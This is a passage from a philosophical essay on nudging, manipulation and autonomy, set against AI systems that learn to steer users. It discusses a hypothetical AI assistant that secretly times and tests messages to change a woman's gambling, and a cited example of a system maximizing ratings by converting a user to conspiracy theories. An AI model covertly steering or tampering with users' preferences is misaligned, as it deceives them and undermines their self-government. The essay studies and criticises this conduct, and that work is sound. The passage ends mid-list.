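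Gregory Mitchell objects that people can overcome such influences by reflecting. For example, asking people for their reasons can weaken the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. Ivanković and Moles imagine Jeff, a school student who reads Carolyn's posters about how layouts affect choices and heeds them for a while, but stops noticing them when his exams come. Nobody has enough attention to reflect in every shop and canteen and on every website, so layouts will still affect many choices.

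Another option is to remove the designer, by keeping behavioural experts out of such jobs or by randomising the layout. Ivanković and Moles grant that where this is possible, it restores some of the moral difference they had denied, but they think it is often impossible or unwise. Behavioural knowledge spreads, and if people in these jobs will have some of it anyway, a Carolyn is better than a Bill. A doctor can't randomise how she words a diagnosis to the patient in front of her. A randomised cafeteria might display iron-enriched food most prominently, which is dangerous for people with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. If Carolyn rules out the harmful layouts first, she is designing again.

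James's case is persuasive. An expert can't escape responsibility for a layout just because it was already there. But a customer could still have a complaint against both Carolyn and James, even though they are in the same position. They may be unable to avoid knowing the layout's effects, but they could tell customers about them, and they don't have to let them determine where the food goes. A customer could accept that Carolyn had to put the salad somewhere and still want to know why she chose that spot.

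### A system that predicts well

Ivanković and Moles mention AI only in a footnote, where they suggest that it might one day eliminate the role of choice architects. But an AI system that predicts its users well seems to fill that role, as Carolyn does, rather than eliminate it. A recommender, which selects the items a user sees, has to put something at the top. If its operator can foresee how each ordering will change what users do, the operator meets Ivanković and Moles's condition.

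This makes the operator responsible for some effects it did not intend. Suppose a company discovers that its existing feed leads problem gamblers to bet more, and leaves the feed alone. The company is then in James's position, and it would not be much of a defence to say that the feed was built for another purpose.

The condition is a weaker excuse for Mara's assistant. In version (b), where the assistant secretly times its messages, it has to send its reminders at some hour, and it may know which hours lead to a bet. But it does not have to keep the timing secret, and it could ask her when she wants to hear from it. It could also pick the hours at random, which is trivial for software but hard to imagine for a park or a diagnosis.

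Version (c) raises a worse difficulty. The assistant learns to predict Mara by secretly trying messages on her, so it starts out like Bill and becomes like Carolyn. If reliable prediction removed her complaint, the assistant would be less blameworthy the longer it had experimented on her. Ivanković and Moles could reply that the experiments were wrong in themselves. This is surely right, but it adds a condition on how a designer acquires her knowledge, which their argument currently lacks.

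The assistant in (c) also knows what works on Mara in particular. Their argument requires only group-level prediction, so it leaves open whether predicting one person well makes the intervention worse.

### A choice that fits because she made it

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch accepts that there is no privileged baseline free of nudges. A cafeteria, for example, has no natural place to put the bacon. He still holds that every effective nudge reduces autonomy to some extent, and he bases this on two values, sovereignty (having the final say) and non-alienation (the fit between a choice and one's deep commitments).

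In Enoch's example, he keeps kosher and cares about it, but is weak-willed around bacon. The cafeteria owner, who knows how people choose, places the bacon away from eye level, and Enoch takes something else. He could still have had the bacon at no extra cost, so his sovereignty is intact. His lunch fits his commitments, so he isn't alienated from it either. Yet something seems to be missing that would be present if he had looked straight at the bacon and walked past.

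Enoch explains what is missing with an analogy from the theory of knowledge. A skilled archer may shoot well and still hit the bullseye by luck, but the full achievement is to hit it because of her skill. Some philosophers similarly think that knowledge is a belief that is true because the believer reasoned well. On Enoch's account, a choice is fully autonomous only if it fits the person's commitments because she had the say over it. With a nudge, she may still have the say and the choice may still fit her commitments, but it no longer fits because she had the say.

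Enoch uses "because" to mean that one thing explains the other. Being among the causes isn't enough, since the temperature in the cafeteria and a kind word from a colleague may have helped the man resist too. Enoch tests for an explanation by asking why the man didn't choose the bacon. On the good day, "it was his choice, and he keeps kosher" is a good answer, but on the day of the nudge, a good answer also has to mention where the owner placed the food.

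Whether an explanation is good depends on context. People normally explain a fire by the match and take the oxygen for granted. In a chamber where sparks are routine and a system is supposed to keep the oxygen out, they would cite the system's failure. Enoch welcomes this dependence because it lets him treat causally identical cases differently. If the owner had put the bacon in the same spot for no particular reason, the placement would seldom come up in an explanation of the diner's lunch, and the diner would have lost less autonomy or none. Likewise, nobody explains the diner's lunch by saying that his parents met 55 years ago, though he wouldn't be there if they hadn't.

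A direct answer to the no-loss claim is that a new influence can be the one that explains a choice, even if thousands of other causes also contributed.

Enoch thinks the loss of autonomy comes in degrees and grows with the effect of the nudge. If hardly anyone leaves a default pension plan, the default explains nearly all of what employees save, whereas their own decisions explain more if the default has a weak effect. An employer who gives good reasons for saving, but uses a deep voice because people trust deep voices, partly persuades and partly nudges.

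A designer who predicts well can pick whichever arrangement has the largest effect. On Ivanković and Moles's view, this skill helps to clear her of wrongdoing, while on Enoch's it allows her to do more damage to autonomy. The two views don't quite contradict each other, because Enoch separates loss of autonomy from wrongdoing. He suggests that whether a nudge wrongs someone depends on what the people involved owe each other. For example, you may owe it to your partner not to always wait until she has had a good dinner before raising the subject of holidays, but you needn't avoid smiling when you ask.

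### Testing Enoch's account

Suppose someone tells Enoch that the dish he is about to take contains bacon, and he puts it back. A good explanation of his choice would mention the person who told him. Taken alone, the explanatory test therefore implies that telling people relevant facts reduces their autonomy, and version (a), in which the assistant shows Mara her losses, would fail it. Enoch replies that the information explains his choice but the manner of its delivery does not, and that information feeds into his reasoning instead of bypassing it. This reply is plausible, but it means that the test needs an added condition about reasoning to distinguish interventions that reduce autonomy from those that don't.

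If a customer is most autonomous when he resists bacon at eye level, the account also seems to imply that the owner should put it there. Enoch answers that autonomy is valuable but isn't something to aim at directly, and that other reasons can outweigh it anyway. He adds that people sometimes have reason to set each other challenges.

The dependence on context is more troubling. Enoch allows, in a footnote, that where everyone takes a lot of nudging for granted, a good explanation may leave it out. A society could then regain autonomy by getting used to nudges. If an assistant had arranged Mara's evenings for ten years, nobody would think to mention it, and on this test she would have lost less autonomy than in the first week. Enoch thinks only contexts relevant to the person should probably count, but he isn't sure exactly how to restrict them.

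One repair is to ask whether she would have chosen the same without the nudge, since the answer doesn't depend on what anybody takes for granted. But this brings back the baseline of what would have happened otherwise. Applied to Mara, it gives a more mixed verdict than Enoch's. Without the assistant she would bet on five evenings in ten, and with it she bets on two. Assuming that it never prompts a bet she would not otherwise have placed, the ten evenings divide as follows:

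- On two, she bets anyway.
- On three, she would have bet, and the assistant stops her.
- On five, she would have stayed off the app without any help.

On the three evenings, she would have bet more than she wants to on reflection. Her betting now fits her commitments better, though not because of her. The assistant didn't cut a link between her say and that fit, because there was none. On the five evenings there may have been such a link, and if the secret messages are now part of the reason her betting fits her commitments, she does suffer the loss Enoch describes. She can't tell the two kinds of evening apart. As Enoch points out about nudges in general, this may also deprive her of something, because she can no longer know that she managed without help.

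So when Enoch says that nudging always upsets autonomy, he is comparing it with an ideal. This is clearest in his discussion of counter-nudges, such as a government nudge that offsets a manipulative advert. He argues that the counter-nudge falls short of a better intervention, because the government could have exposed the advertiser's trick and taught people to avoid it. But he accepts that a nudge may leave a person more autonomous overall than she would have been without it. A choice can therefore be less than fully autonomous even if the nudge did not reduce the person's autonomy overall.

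For Mara, both comparisons matter. If the app is exploiting her loneliness, a secretly timed message may leave her no worse off than the app would have. But the assistant could have shown her the losses and asked what she wanted. If that would have worked about as well, the app's influence doesn't justify the secrecy.

### Baselines in AI research

Researchers who want to limit how far an AI system changes its users need a baseline they can put into a formula. Micah Carroll and three colleagues proposed one for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They estimate how users' preferences would shift under a recommender that picks items at random. They call these "natural preference shifts" and regard them as approximating what would happen with no recommender. If a real system produces very different shifts, someone should investigate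 it. In their running example, preferences under the random recommender stay fairly spread out and drift in the opposite direction to the push from two trained systems.

The paper acknowledges that its method will also penalise some harmless systems, because no list of safe shifts will be complete. The approximation may also be inaccurate, since even a random feed may influence the person scrolling through it.

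In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write that anyone who says a system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" They compare the system's behavior with an inaction policy, a rule under which the system always does nothing. By their definition, a system influences a person if, compared with inaction, it changes the probabilities of the different ways her evaluations might develop. Those evaluations depend on anything that affects how she rates what the system does, including her beliefs and emotions.

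Measuring influence doesn't settle whose evaluations should decide whether it was good. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but once the system has converted him, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings, each taken at the time he gives it, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system, and several correspond to the baselines in Mara's case:

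- Judging by the person's initial evaluations can lock them in. A therapy chatbot might go on encouraging the unhealthy thinking that a patient endorsed on his first day.
- Judging by the evaluations she would have developed under inaction avoids this, but gives up on helping her do better than that.
- Judging by some privileged set, such as her evaluations once someone has corrected for her biases, requires a decision about which set is the right one.
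- Judging by the evaluations she ends up with gives the system a reason to produce the approval itself, as the surgeon did who operated on Mara in her sleep.

Their most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction on every set of evaluations Mara could come to have. If she could become thoroughly hooked on betting, that version of her would presumably reject any effective help, so the assistant would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a real system.

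Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on influence in place of a ban. Let θ(t) stand for a person's preferences at time t, π for the system's policy, and π₀ for a baseline policy. The gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d( E[θ(t) | π], E[θ(t) | π₀] )

where E is the expected value and d is some measure of distance. The system may use policy π only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

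B is a budget for the total influence up to the final time T, and δ caps the gap at any one time.

Kanwal and Tran let behaviour stand in for unobservable preferences, so Mara's chance of betting can serve as θ. In winter, spring and summer, it might be 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 with the assistant, and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 without it. The gaps are 0, 0.15 and 0.30, totalling 0.45. If the budget B is 0.50 and the cap δ is 0.20, the assistant stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in summer.

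The formula has two odd consequences. A lasting improvement uses up more of the budget than a brief one. If Mara stays at 0.20 in the autumn while her baseline stays at 0.50, the total rises to 0.75 and the assistant is over budget, though nothing further has happened to her. The formula also compares only expected values, so it could show no gap for a policy that was equally likely to push her up or down. The 2024 definition would detect a difference because it compares whole sets of probabilities.

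More importantly, the constraint doesn't distinguish version (a) from version (c). If seeing her losses moved Mara along the same path as months of secret testing, both would use the same amount of the budget. Kanwal and Tran do propose further constraints, including that a system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate and that she should endorse the result afterwards. Where nobody can inspect how the system produced a change, limiting the change's size is still a useful safeguard against large losses of autonomy, but it is a poor measure of whether such a loss occurred.

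The result also depends on the choice of baseline, π₀. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and, for education, comparison with a human tutor. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's existing preferences reflect harm, as in addiction. Mara's 0.50 is partly a result of the betting app's influence. If the assistant's limit is measured from 0.50, the baseline includes that influence, and the assistant may undo only a limited amount of it. To apply the same limit to the app, someone would have to estimate how often she would bet if she had never installed it.

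## Whether being steered by an agent differs from being shaped by circumstances

A run of postponed matches and a month of secret messages could each reduce Mara's betting by the same amount. Many people would still say that only the messages reduced her autonomy. Anyone who claims that intervening in an already influenced choice doesn't reduce autonomy has to call this a mistake, since the messages and the postponements are both outside causes.

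Philosophers have discussed this comparison mainly in debates over determinism, where they usually ask whether a person is morally responsible for what she did, meaning whether she deserves praise or blame for it. Responsibility isn't the same as autonomy, and the difference matters a great deal at one point below, but the cases in these debates also concern whether it makes a difference who or what is behind a choice.

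### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom thinks that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame for anything. His four-case argument begins with a man whom others manipulate and moves in small steps to a man whom nobody manipulates. In every case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons while meeting the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He acts in character and on no irresistible desire, he approves of the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons in a sane and stable way, and he is able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises the cases:

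1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by a radio-like technology. They produce his mental states moment by moment, and the resulting train of reasoning leads him to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, and in his circumstances this causes him to kill her.
3. Plum is an ordinary man. His home and community trained him rigorously to be just as selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
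4. Plum is an ordinary man with a normal upbringing, in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. Case 2 only adds a delay, Case 3 replaces strange causes with familiar ones, and in Case 4 the causes determine everything that happens, not just Plum's character. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom explains all four verdicts by arguing that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

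Critics objected that if scientists produce every thought in Case 1, Plum is hardly the one thinking. In a later version, which Buckareff (2025) discusses in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, the scientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This strengthens his tendency to reason selfishly and guarantees a decision he would not otherwise have made. In *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, Matheson (2015) thinks that Pereboom weakened his argument in response to one such critic, and that the original version can survive her objection. The later version is more useful here because advertisers and apps also work by strengthening a tendency at the right moment.

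### A life designed in advance

Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic universe, she can work out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. In the version in Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, the event is the theft of a wallet. Ernie grows up mentally healthy and self-controlled, finds the wallet, thinks it over and keeps it.

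Compare him with Bernie, whose parents conceived him in the usual way. Bernie also lives in a deterministic universe, deliberates just as Ernie does and also keeps a wallet. If Ernie is not responsible, and nothing relevant distinguishes him from Bernie, then Bernie isn't responsible either. (Mele himself is undecided about whether responsibility is compatible with determinism.)

Diana finishes her work before Ernie exists, so she never overrides any of his capacities or values. In another of Mele's cases, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill a neighbour, reflects, sees that the desire fits her new values, and kills him. Mele's historical account explains what is wrong in Sally's case, because the psychologists bypassed her capacity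 to assess her own values, but it can't explain Ernie's case in the same way.

In Mele's reverse case, psychologists make Chuck as kind as Sally used to be, and he then does charitable deeds. Many people would give him no credit for them. If they are right, an intervention can undermine a person's responsibility even when it improves him.

### The premise they share with the no-loss claim

De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form of these arguments:

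1. The manipulated person is not responsible for what he does.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes him from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do.

In its intact-autonomy form, the no-loss claim relies on much the same second premise but runs in the opposite direction:

1. People whom upbringing and circumstances have shaped can be autonomous.
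2. Nothing relevant to autonomy distinguishes this shaping from steering by an agent.
3. So a person whom an agent steers can be just as autonomous.

The premise that there is no difference implies only that both people are autonomous or neither is. Pereboom is confident that Plum is not free in Case 1 and concludes that nobody is, while the defender of the no-loss claim is confident that ordinary people are autonomous and concludes that Plum, or Mara, is too. Each has to explain why we should reject the other's starting point. If determinism is true, people who prefer the no-autonomy form can accept Pereboom's conclusion.

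The no-loss claim also relies on the premise for more than Pereboom does. He compares different men who have the same psychology when they act, whereas in Mara's case we compare one woman with and without an intervention that changes her psychology. If an intervention left her unable to take in any reason against betting, she would fail the compatibilist conditions, and the premise would not apply to her. Even if Plum is exactly as responsible in Case 1 as in Case 4, it doesn't follow that he lost nothing when the button was pressed, because without it he would have reasoned differently and White would be alive.

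### Accepting the premise

Those who give what McKenna calls a hard-line reply accept that manipulation and ordinary determination do not relevantly differ, but deny that the manipulated person lacks responsibility. Harry Frankfurt takes the hardest line, writing that how autonomous a person's choice is, and how freely he acts, "do not depend on the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose". On this view, it does not matter whether nature or a manipulator made Plum selfish.

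Of the philosophers discussed here, Frankfurt comes closest to the no-loss claim, and he writes explicitly about autonomy. But he can't accept the claim for all interventions, because on his account a person still loses autonomy when an intervention gets her to act on a desire she disowns.

McKenna's own hard line is more cautious. He starts with Case 4 and asks the reader to imagine Plum in detail, as a man who had a full moral upbringing and can feel remorse, resentment and pride. Someone who is undecided about determinism should say only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, she should say the same about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1. McKenna thinks this defeats Pereboom's argument, which depends on Plum clearly lacking responsibility in Case 1.

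To make this easier to accept, McKenna describes a woman called Ann. As a child she watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy, and she came to believe that nobody should squander life. Ann sees this history as a source of her autonomy, not an obstacle to her freedom. Following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, McKenna also points out that a religious conversion or the birth of a child can transform a person's values without her choosing the change. Mele replies that people can usually accept or reject such changes as they happen. McKenna thinks they sometimes can't, and that we hold them responsible anyway.

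Pereboom answers that someone who is undecided about Case 4 can stay open-minded and let a clearer case, such as Case 1, settle it. McKenna accepts that Case 1 should somewhat raise that person's confidence in Pereboom's conclusion, but he thinks that the example of Ann should lower it again. He also thinks that philosophers should trust reactions to lives like Ann's more than reactions to remote-controlled professors. Pereboom admits that it counts against his view that most people would call Ann free.

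None of this helps the no-loss claim much. McKenna transfers doubt from one case to another, so a defender who borrowed his argument could conclude only that it is unclear whether steering takes away autonomy. Ann's history also lacks the feature in dispute, as McKenna notes, because nobody arranged it to shape her. If she found out that a doctor had deliberately prolonged her parent's illness to teach her the value of life, she might keep the conviction, but she could well stop thinking of it as something she had made of her own experience.

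John Fischer suggests that someone can be responsible without being autonomous, and that when people react to manipulated agents, they are noticing a lack of autonomy. A man whose domineering brother pressures him for months until he joins a fraud may deserve blame, though the decision was much less his own than most of his decisions. If Fischer is right, a philosopher can take the hard line on Plum's guilt and still hold that the scientists took away his autonomy.

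### Denying the premise

Philosophers who give a soft-line reply argue that manipulation differs in a relevant way from ordinary determination. Some say the difference is bypassing, as Mele does in Sally's case. Others say it is being subject to another agent's will. De Marco and Cyr examine views of this second kind in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*.

One way to test the second idea is to remove the manipulator. Natalie is as kind as Sally was until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her values just as the psychologists changed Sally's. She kills her neighbour the next day. If Natalie isn't responsible, the explanation can't be that somebody controlled her. Pereboom similarly replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases favour the views that focus on a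 manipulator, but De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, disagrees and finds that they give someone who believes in bypassing no reason to abandon that view.

Natalie's case shows that some circumstances can take away a person's autonomy as thoroughly as a manipulator can, but it doesn't follow that manipulators are as harmless as most circumstances.

Another of Mele's cases points the other way. Carl has resolved not to snack for six months, but he has a few resistible urges a day and sometimes gives in. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages at him, which add about one urge a day. Carl gives in to about 5 percent of these extra urges, so he eats about nine extra snacks over the six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from a message. This seems right about each snack. But Carl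 governed his eating slightly less well than he would have without the messages, and he would have suffered the same small loss if a new bakery under his window had caused the extra urges.

McKenna's general worry about soft-line replies is that, whatever condition a compatibilist says the manipulated person fails to meet, an opponent can redesign the manipulation so that the person meets it. For example, Sally's psychologists bypassed her capacities, but Diana avoids bypassing anyone's capacities by starting with a zygote. A lasting reply would have to find a difference inherent in manipulation.

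### Which cause the action follows

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias think they have found one. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, set out their account, which starts from interventionism. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else directly, would change the second. Bernie's decision caused the theft, because if he had decided differently there would have been none. Ernie's decision caused his theft for the same reason, but so did Diana's design, and countless events in the distant past were causes of what Bernie did. So knowing what the causes are doesn't separate the two men. (Deery and Nahmias call them Danny and Manny.)

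Deery and Nahmias therefore compare how strong the causal links are. They use two conditions, to which Tierney and Glick give the names reliability and stability:

- One link is more reliable than another if, with the background held fixed, it predicts the outcome under a wider range of changes to the cause.
- One link is more stable than another if it goes on predicting the outcome under a wider range of changes to the background.

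The causal source of an action is the cause with the strongest link to it. A person is fully free and responsible only if her own decision-making is the causal source of what she does.

Intentions tend to have stable links to their results, because people adapt when circumstances change. The psychologist William James observed that iron filings drawn to a magnet simply stick to a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo finds a way round a wall between him and Juliet. Bernie would still take the wallet if it were raining or if the wallet were a different colour, though not if a police officer appeared. An event in the remote past has no such stable link to the theft. If Bernie's sister had rung with exciting news, he would have walked past the wallet, even though the distant event had still occurred. Diana, who planned Ernie's theft, would have foreseen such a call and arranged for his phone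 to be switched off. Her plan has a more stable link to the theft than Ernie's own decision has, so she is the source of what he does, whereas the past is not the source of what Bernie does.

The same reasoning applies to Mara. Suppose she decides at six o'clock not to bet that evening, and she doesn't. We then vary the evening in ten ways. In one, a friend sends her a tip; in another, the app offers a free bet; in another, she has had a miserable day at work. For each possible cause of her not betting, we count the variations in which it would still have led her not to bet. The figures are invented and measure only stability, assuming the causes are equally reliable.

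| Cause | Variations with no bet |
|---|---|
| Mara's decision at six | 6 of 10 |
| A news story about debt that she happened to read last month | 2 of 10 |
| The assistant showing her last year's losses, as in version (a) | 3 of 10 |
| The assistant adapting its messages until she stops, as in version (c) | 9 of 10 |

If the news story led her to decide, she is still the source of her quiet evening, by six to two. She is also the source in version (a), by six to three. In version (c), the assistant is the source, by nine to six, because it sends a different message when the friend's tip arrives.

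The result is different again in version (d), where she asked for the same treatment. Because the assistant acts on her request, the request would also lead to nine evenings without a bet. Deery and Nahmias allow ties, so she and the assistant would both be sources, provided that the assistant would stop if she told it to.

This directly answers the premise that all outside causes are of the same kind. The past may determine everything Mara does, but little about it would keep her off the app if her evening went differently.

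### Objections to causal sourcehood

Tierney and Glick argue that the two conditions can conflict. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision has the more reliable link to the murder, since she could have chosen many other methods and days and the victim would still have died. The boss's decision has the more stable link. Someone killing for fun might stay at home if she caught a cold, but an assassin with a contract would go anyway, and if she failed, the boss could hire another.

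If a source has to rank higher on both conditions, neither candidate is the source, and neither is responsible for the murder. If ranking higher on either condition is enough, Ernie becomes a source of his theft, because his decision is just as reliable as Diana's, and the difference between him and Bernie disappears. If only stability counts, the assassin is not responsible. A distracted driver who hits a pothole might not be responsible either, if the pothole would have led to a crash under a wider range of circumstances than his distraction would.

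These cases seriously weaken the account as a theory of blame, but they do less damage to it as a way of finding out what an outcome depends on, which is useful to know whoever is at fault. Tierney and Glick themselves say that if the pothole has the most stable link to the crash, then other things being equal, filling it in is the best way to prevent the crash.

Their objection to a version in which sourcehood comes in degrees is more serious here. Ernie's decision is linked to his theft as strongly as Bernie's is to his. Diana is a stronger source than Ernie, but her presence would make him a weaker one only if the shares had to add up to a fixed total, and people who act together can each be fully responsible for the result. Similarly, Mara's decision scores six out of ten whether or not the assistant exists. The account implies that the assistant is steering her, but it doesn't yet show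 that she has lost anything.

The reason is that Deery and Nahmias leave the manipulator out when they measure the manipulated person's own link to her action. If we leave the assistant in, and also ask what would happen if Mara decided at six that she did want to bet, the figures might look like this:

| | She decides to bet | She decides not to bet | Difference her decision makes |
|---|---|---|---|
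| Without the assistant | Bets in 9 of 10 | Bets in 4 of 10 | 5 |
| With the assistant in version (c) | Bets in 2 of 10 | Bets in 1 of 10 | 1 |

Her decision changes what happens in five variations out of ten without the assistant, but in only one with it. The influence of her father and the adverts does not reduce this loss, because the top row already includes that influence.

But a friend who argued with her all evening might produce the same figures, so a weaker link doesn't prove that she lost autonomy. It also matters whether the friend would have failed to persuade her with bad arguments. If so, she was still judging for herself, and she replaced her decision at six with a later one. In version (c) the assistant keeps whatever message works, whether or not the argument is good.

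### Whether the past fixes a path

Torek leaves the dispute about strength open and points out that Diana's control over the theft doesn't depend on how Ernie deliberates. If Ernie had been inclined to reason differently, she would have found other motives to use on him.

Torek thinks the past as people normally describe it is just as independent of Bernie, since nothing he does can alter it. But Torek thinks the past that would determine a theft thirty years later does depend on what Bernie does. Tiny differences grow over time, so the determining conditions have to include the state of every particle that could affect the outcome. Under the most plausible deterministic laws, the complete state of the world at one time fixes earlier states as well as later ones. So if Bernie had left the wallet where it was, the microscopic past would have been different too.

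Torek defends this with a parallel. When Alice leaves for work at eight, she disturbs the air, which contributes to a particular snowflake blowing off an Antarctic ice shelf two weeks later. If she had left a second earlier, a different snowflake would have blown off. She can't control snowflakes, but nobody would infer that she can't control when she leaves for work. Torek thinks microscopic facts about the past give us no better reason to infer this. Something limits a person's control only if it would be there whatever the person did, which is true of Diana's plan but not of the microscopic past.

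An incompatibilist will object that Bernie can't make use of this dependence because he can't choose which past he had. Torek agrees that Bernie doesn't cause or control the past, so his argument persuades only those who accept his test for what limits control. The argument also relies on a goddess, Diana, who isn't subject to the laws of physics. Torek argues that if those laws applied to her, she would either be unable to control Ernie or be so closely connected to him that the two would be one agent.

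In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, a later paper, Deery and Nahmias argue that in a universe with laws like ours, nobody could do what Diana does, even if determinism is true. For example, suppose someone sets up a chain of 5,000 dominoes that should take 500 seconds to fall and then light up a "Happy New Year" sign. As the first domino topples, a solar flare leaves the sun, and its radiation arrives just in time to disable the sign's switch. She could not have known this would happen, however much she knew about everything that had reached her, because no information travels faster than light.

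This limits what the zygote argument can prove about people like us, but it doesn't make real manipulators harmless. De Marco and Cyr point out that people still judge victims of manipulation not responsible when the plan had a small chance of failing, for example because the victim might have fainted first. A manipulator who can't foresee everything can also stay and make corrections. Torek notes that if Diana kept intervening to correct things, she would surpass Ernie in reliability as well as stability. Mara's father could no longer adjust his influence once she left home, whereas an assistant on her phone can respond to what she did an hour ago.

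### The complaint against another person

Several philosophers think the difference lies in the relation between the person who steers and the person being steered. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch write that nudges may threaten a person's "control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). To the extent that nudges undermine her control over her deliberation, they consider nudges, at first sight, as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as open coercion. Jeremy Waldron finds "an element of insult" in being nudged, because someone else uses his capacity to choose as a mere means, even if the ends are his own.

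In the best-known theory of this kind of relation, the political philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases and she cannot check that power. A slave whose kindly master never gives him an order is still unfree, because he lives at the master's mercy. Alien control is closely related to domination. On such a view, being subject to an agent obviously differs from being subject to the weather, because the weather has no will.

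Andreas Schmidt argues, however, that a government can nudge its citizens without subjecting them to alien control if the nudges are suitably transparent and citizens have democratic control over them. He adds that such nudges can help to contain the power of private companies, which nudge people less openly. Gingerich is also concerned about visibility. If a hospital puts attractive stairs where everyone sees them, visitors are less likely to notice a policy at work than if the hospital banned healthy people from the lifts, and so are less likely to organise against the policy. He concludes that governments should avoid nudging where it stops people from engaging with the reasons for a decision that is important for them to make themselves, but not that they should avoid it in general.

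The case of the kindly master suggests that these relations can wrong a person without reducing her autonomy. If the company behind Mara's assistant could secretly steer her but never did, she would be under its power but would still govern her betting exactly as before. Relational accounts such as Marina Oshana's treat the power itself as a loss of autonomy, while on the hierarchical, historical and reasons-responsive accounts her autonomy is so far unaffected.

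Sally and Natalie undergo the same change, and it seems to leave them equally unable to govern themselves by the values they had, but only Sally has somebody to resent. According to De Marco and Cyr, David Alm thinks that having reason to resent the manipulation distinguishes manipulated people from merely determined ones, and is enough to show that the manipulated people lack responsibility. This doesn't fit the cases well. Carl has good reason to resent the subliminal messages but is still responsible for eating the snacks, and Natalie seems no freer than Sally even though she has nobody to resent.

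So the relation between the two people mainly explains why the person has a complaint against somebody, while the change in her ability to govern her choices explains what she lost. The relation can lead to a loss later, for instance if she starts to consider what the other person will allow when she chooses. But even if a defender of the no-loss claim showed that Mara lost no autonomy, the company might still have wronged her by taking power over her without her knowledge.

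### A system without intentions of its own

Suppose Mara's assistant is software with no intentions, and it adjusts its messages to lower a measure of how often she bets. If steering requires a will, the assistant may seem to be another circumstance shaping her choices.

Buckareff's account of direct manipulation gives one reason to doubt this. He starts from Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and then decides to produce the matching movements in his body. The man's arm moves as he intended, but only through somebody else's decision, so Buckareff denies that the man performs the action. He adds that the go-between need not be a person. If a surgeon implants a device programmed to carry out the surgeon's intentions, the device acts as the surgeon's proxy. Messages on a phone are far less direct than either of these, and Mara certainly still acts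 when she closes the app. But if a company sets the assistant to reduce her betting, the company is also steering her by proxy.

This doesn't cover effects that nobody intended. A company might build a recommender to increase viewing, and the system might end up showing lonely people late-night clips that keep them watching, and betting, without anybody at the company knowing. This particular effect then doesn't subject the viewer to anyone's will. She may still be at the mercy of the company, which can change the system's target whenever it likes. Once the company discovers the effect, it is in the same position as the cafeteria manager who knowingly keeps an existing layout.

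The absence of intentions makes less difference under Deery and Nahmias's conditions. A force field that appeared by chance and made Plum selfish would be only weakly linked to the murder, because it wouldn't keep him on course if his circumstances changed. Software that learns from feedback is more like Romeo than like the filings, since it will send another message if one fails. Deery and Nahmias developed their account for cases involving agents, but neither condition refers to a mind. Diana's intentions were a threat to Ernie because they held the outcome steady while everything else varied, and a feedback loop can do that too.

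So we can tell whether the assistant reduced Mara's autonomy without knowing whether it has intentions. But to tell who wronged her, we need to know what the people who built it, set its target or kept it running intended and foresaw.

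## Telling influence from control

Skinner used "control" for anything that makes a behaviour more likely. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the word a much narrower meaning: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A child with a remote-controlled car can make it turn left, turn right or stop. Wind can push the car off course and a slope can speed it up, but neither controls the car, because wind and slopes don't want it to go anywhere.

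By this definition, Mara's genes don't control her. They may have made her fonder of risk than her sister, and so have influenced every bet she has placed, but they have no target for this evening and can't respond to what she does. The same goes for her childhood. In the lecture *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) distinguishes causation from control by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't correct its path after firing, while a drone pilot can correct the drone's path throughout the flight. Dennett points out that the pilot's control depends entirely on current feedback about what each push of the joystick has done. He thinks neither the pilot's control of the drone nor a person's control of herself depends on whether determinism is true.

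To control a person, someone or something seems to need:

- a target, which is the option it is set to bring about;
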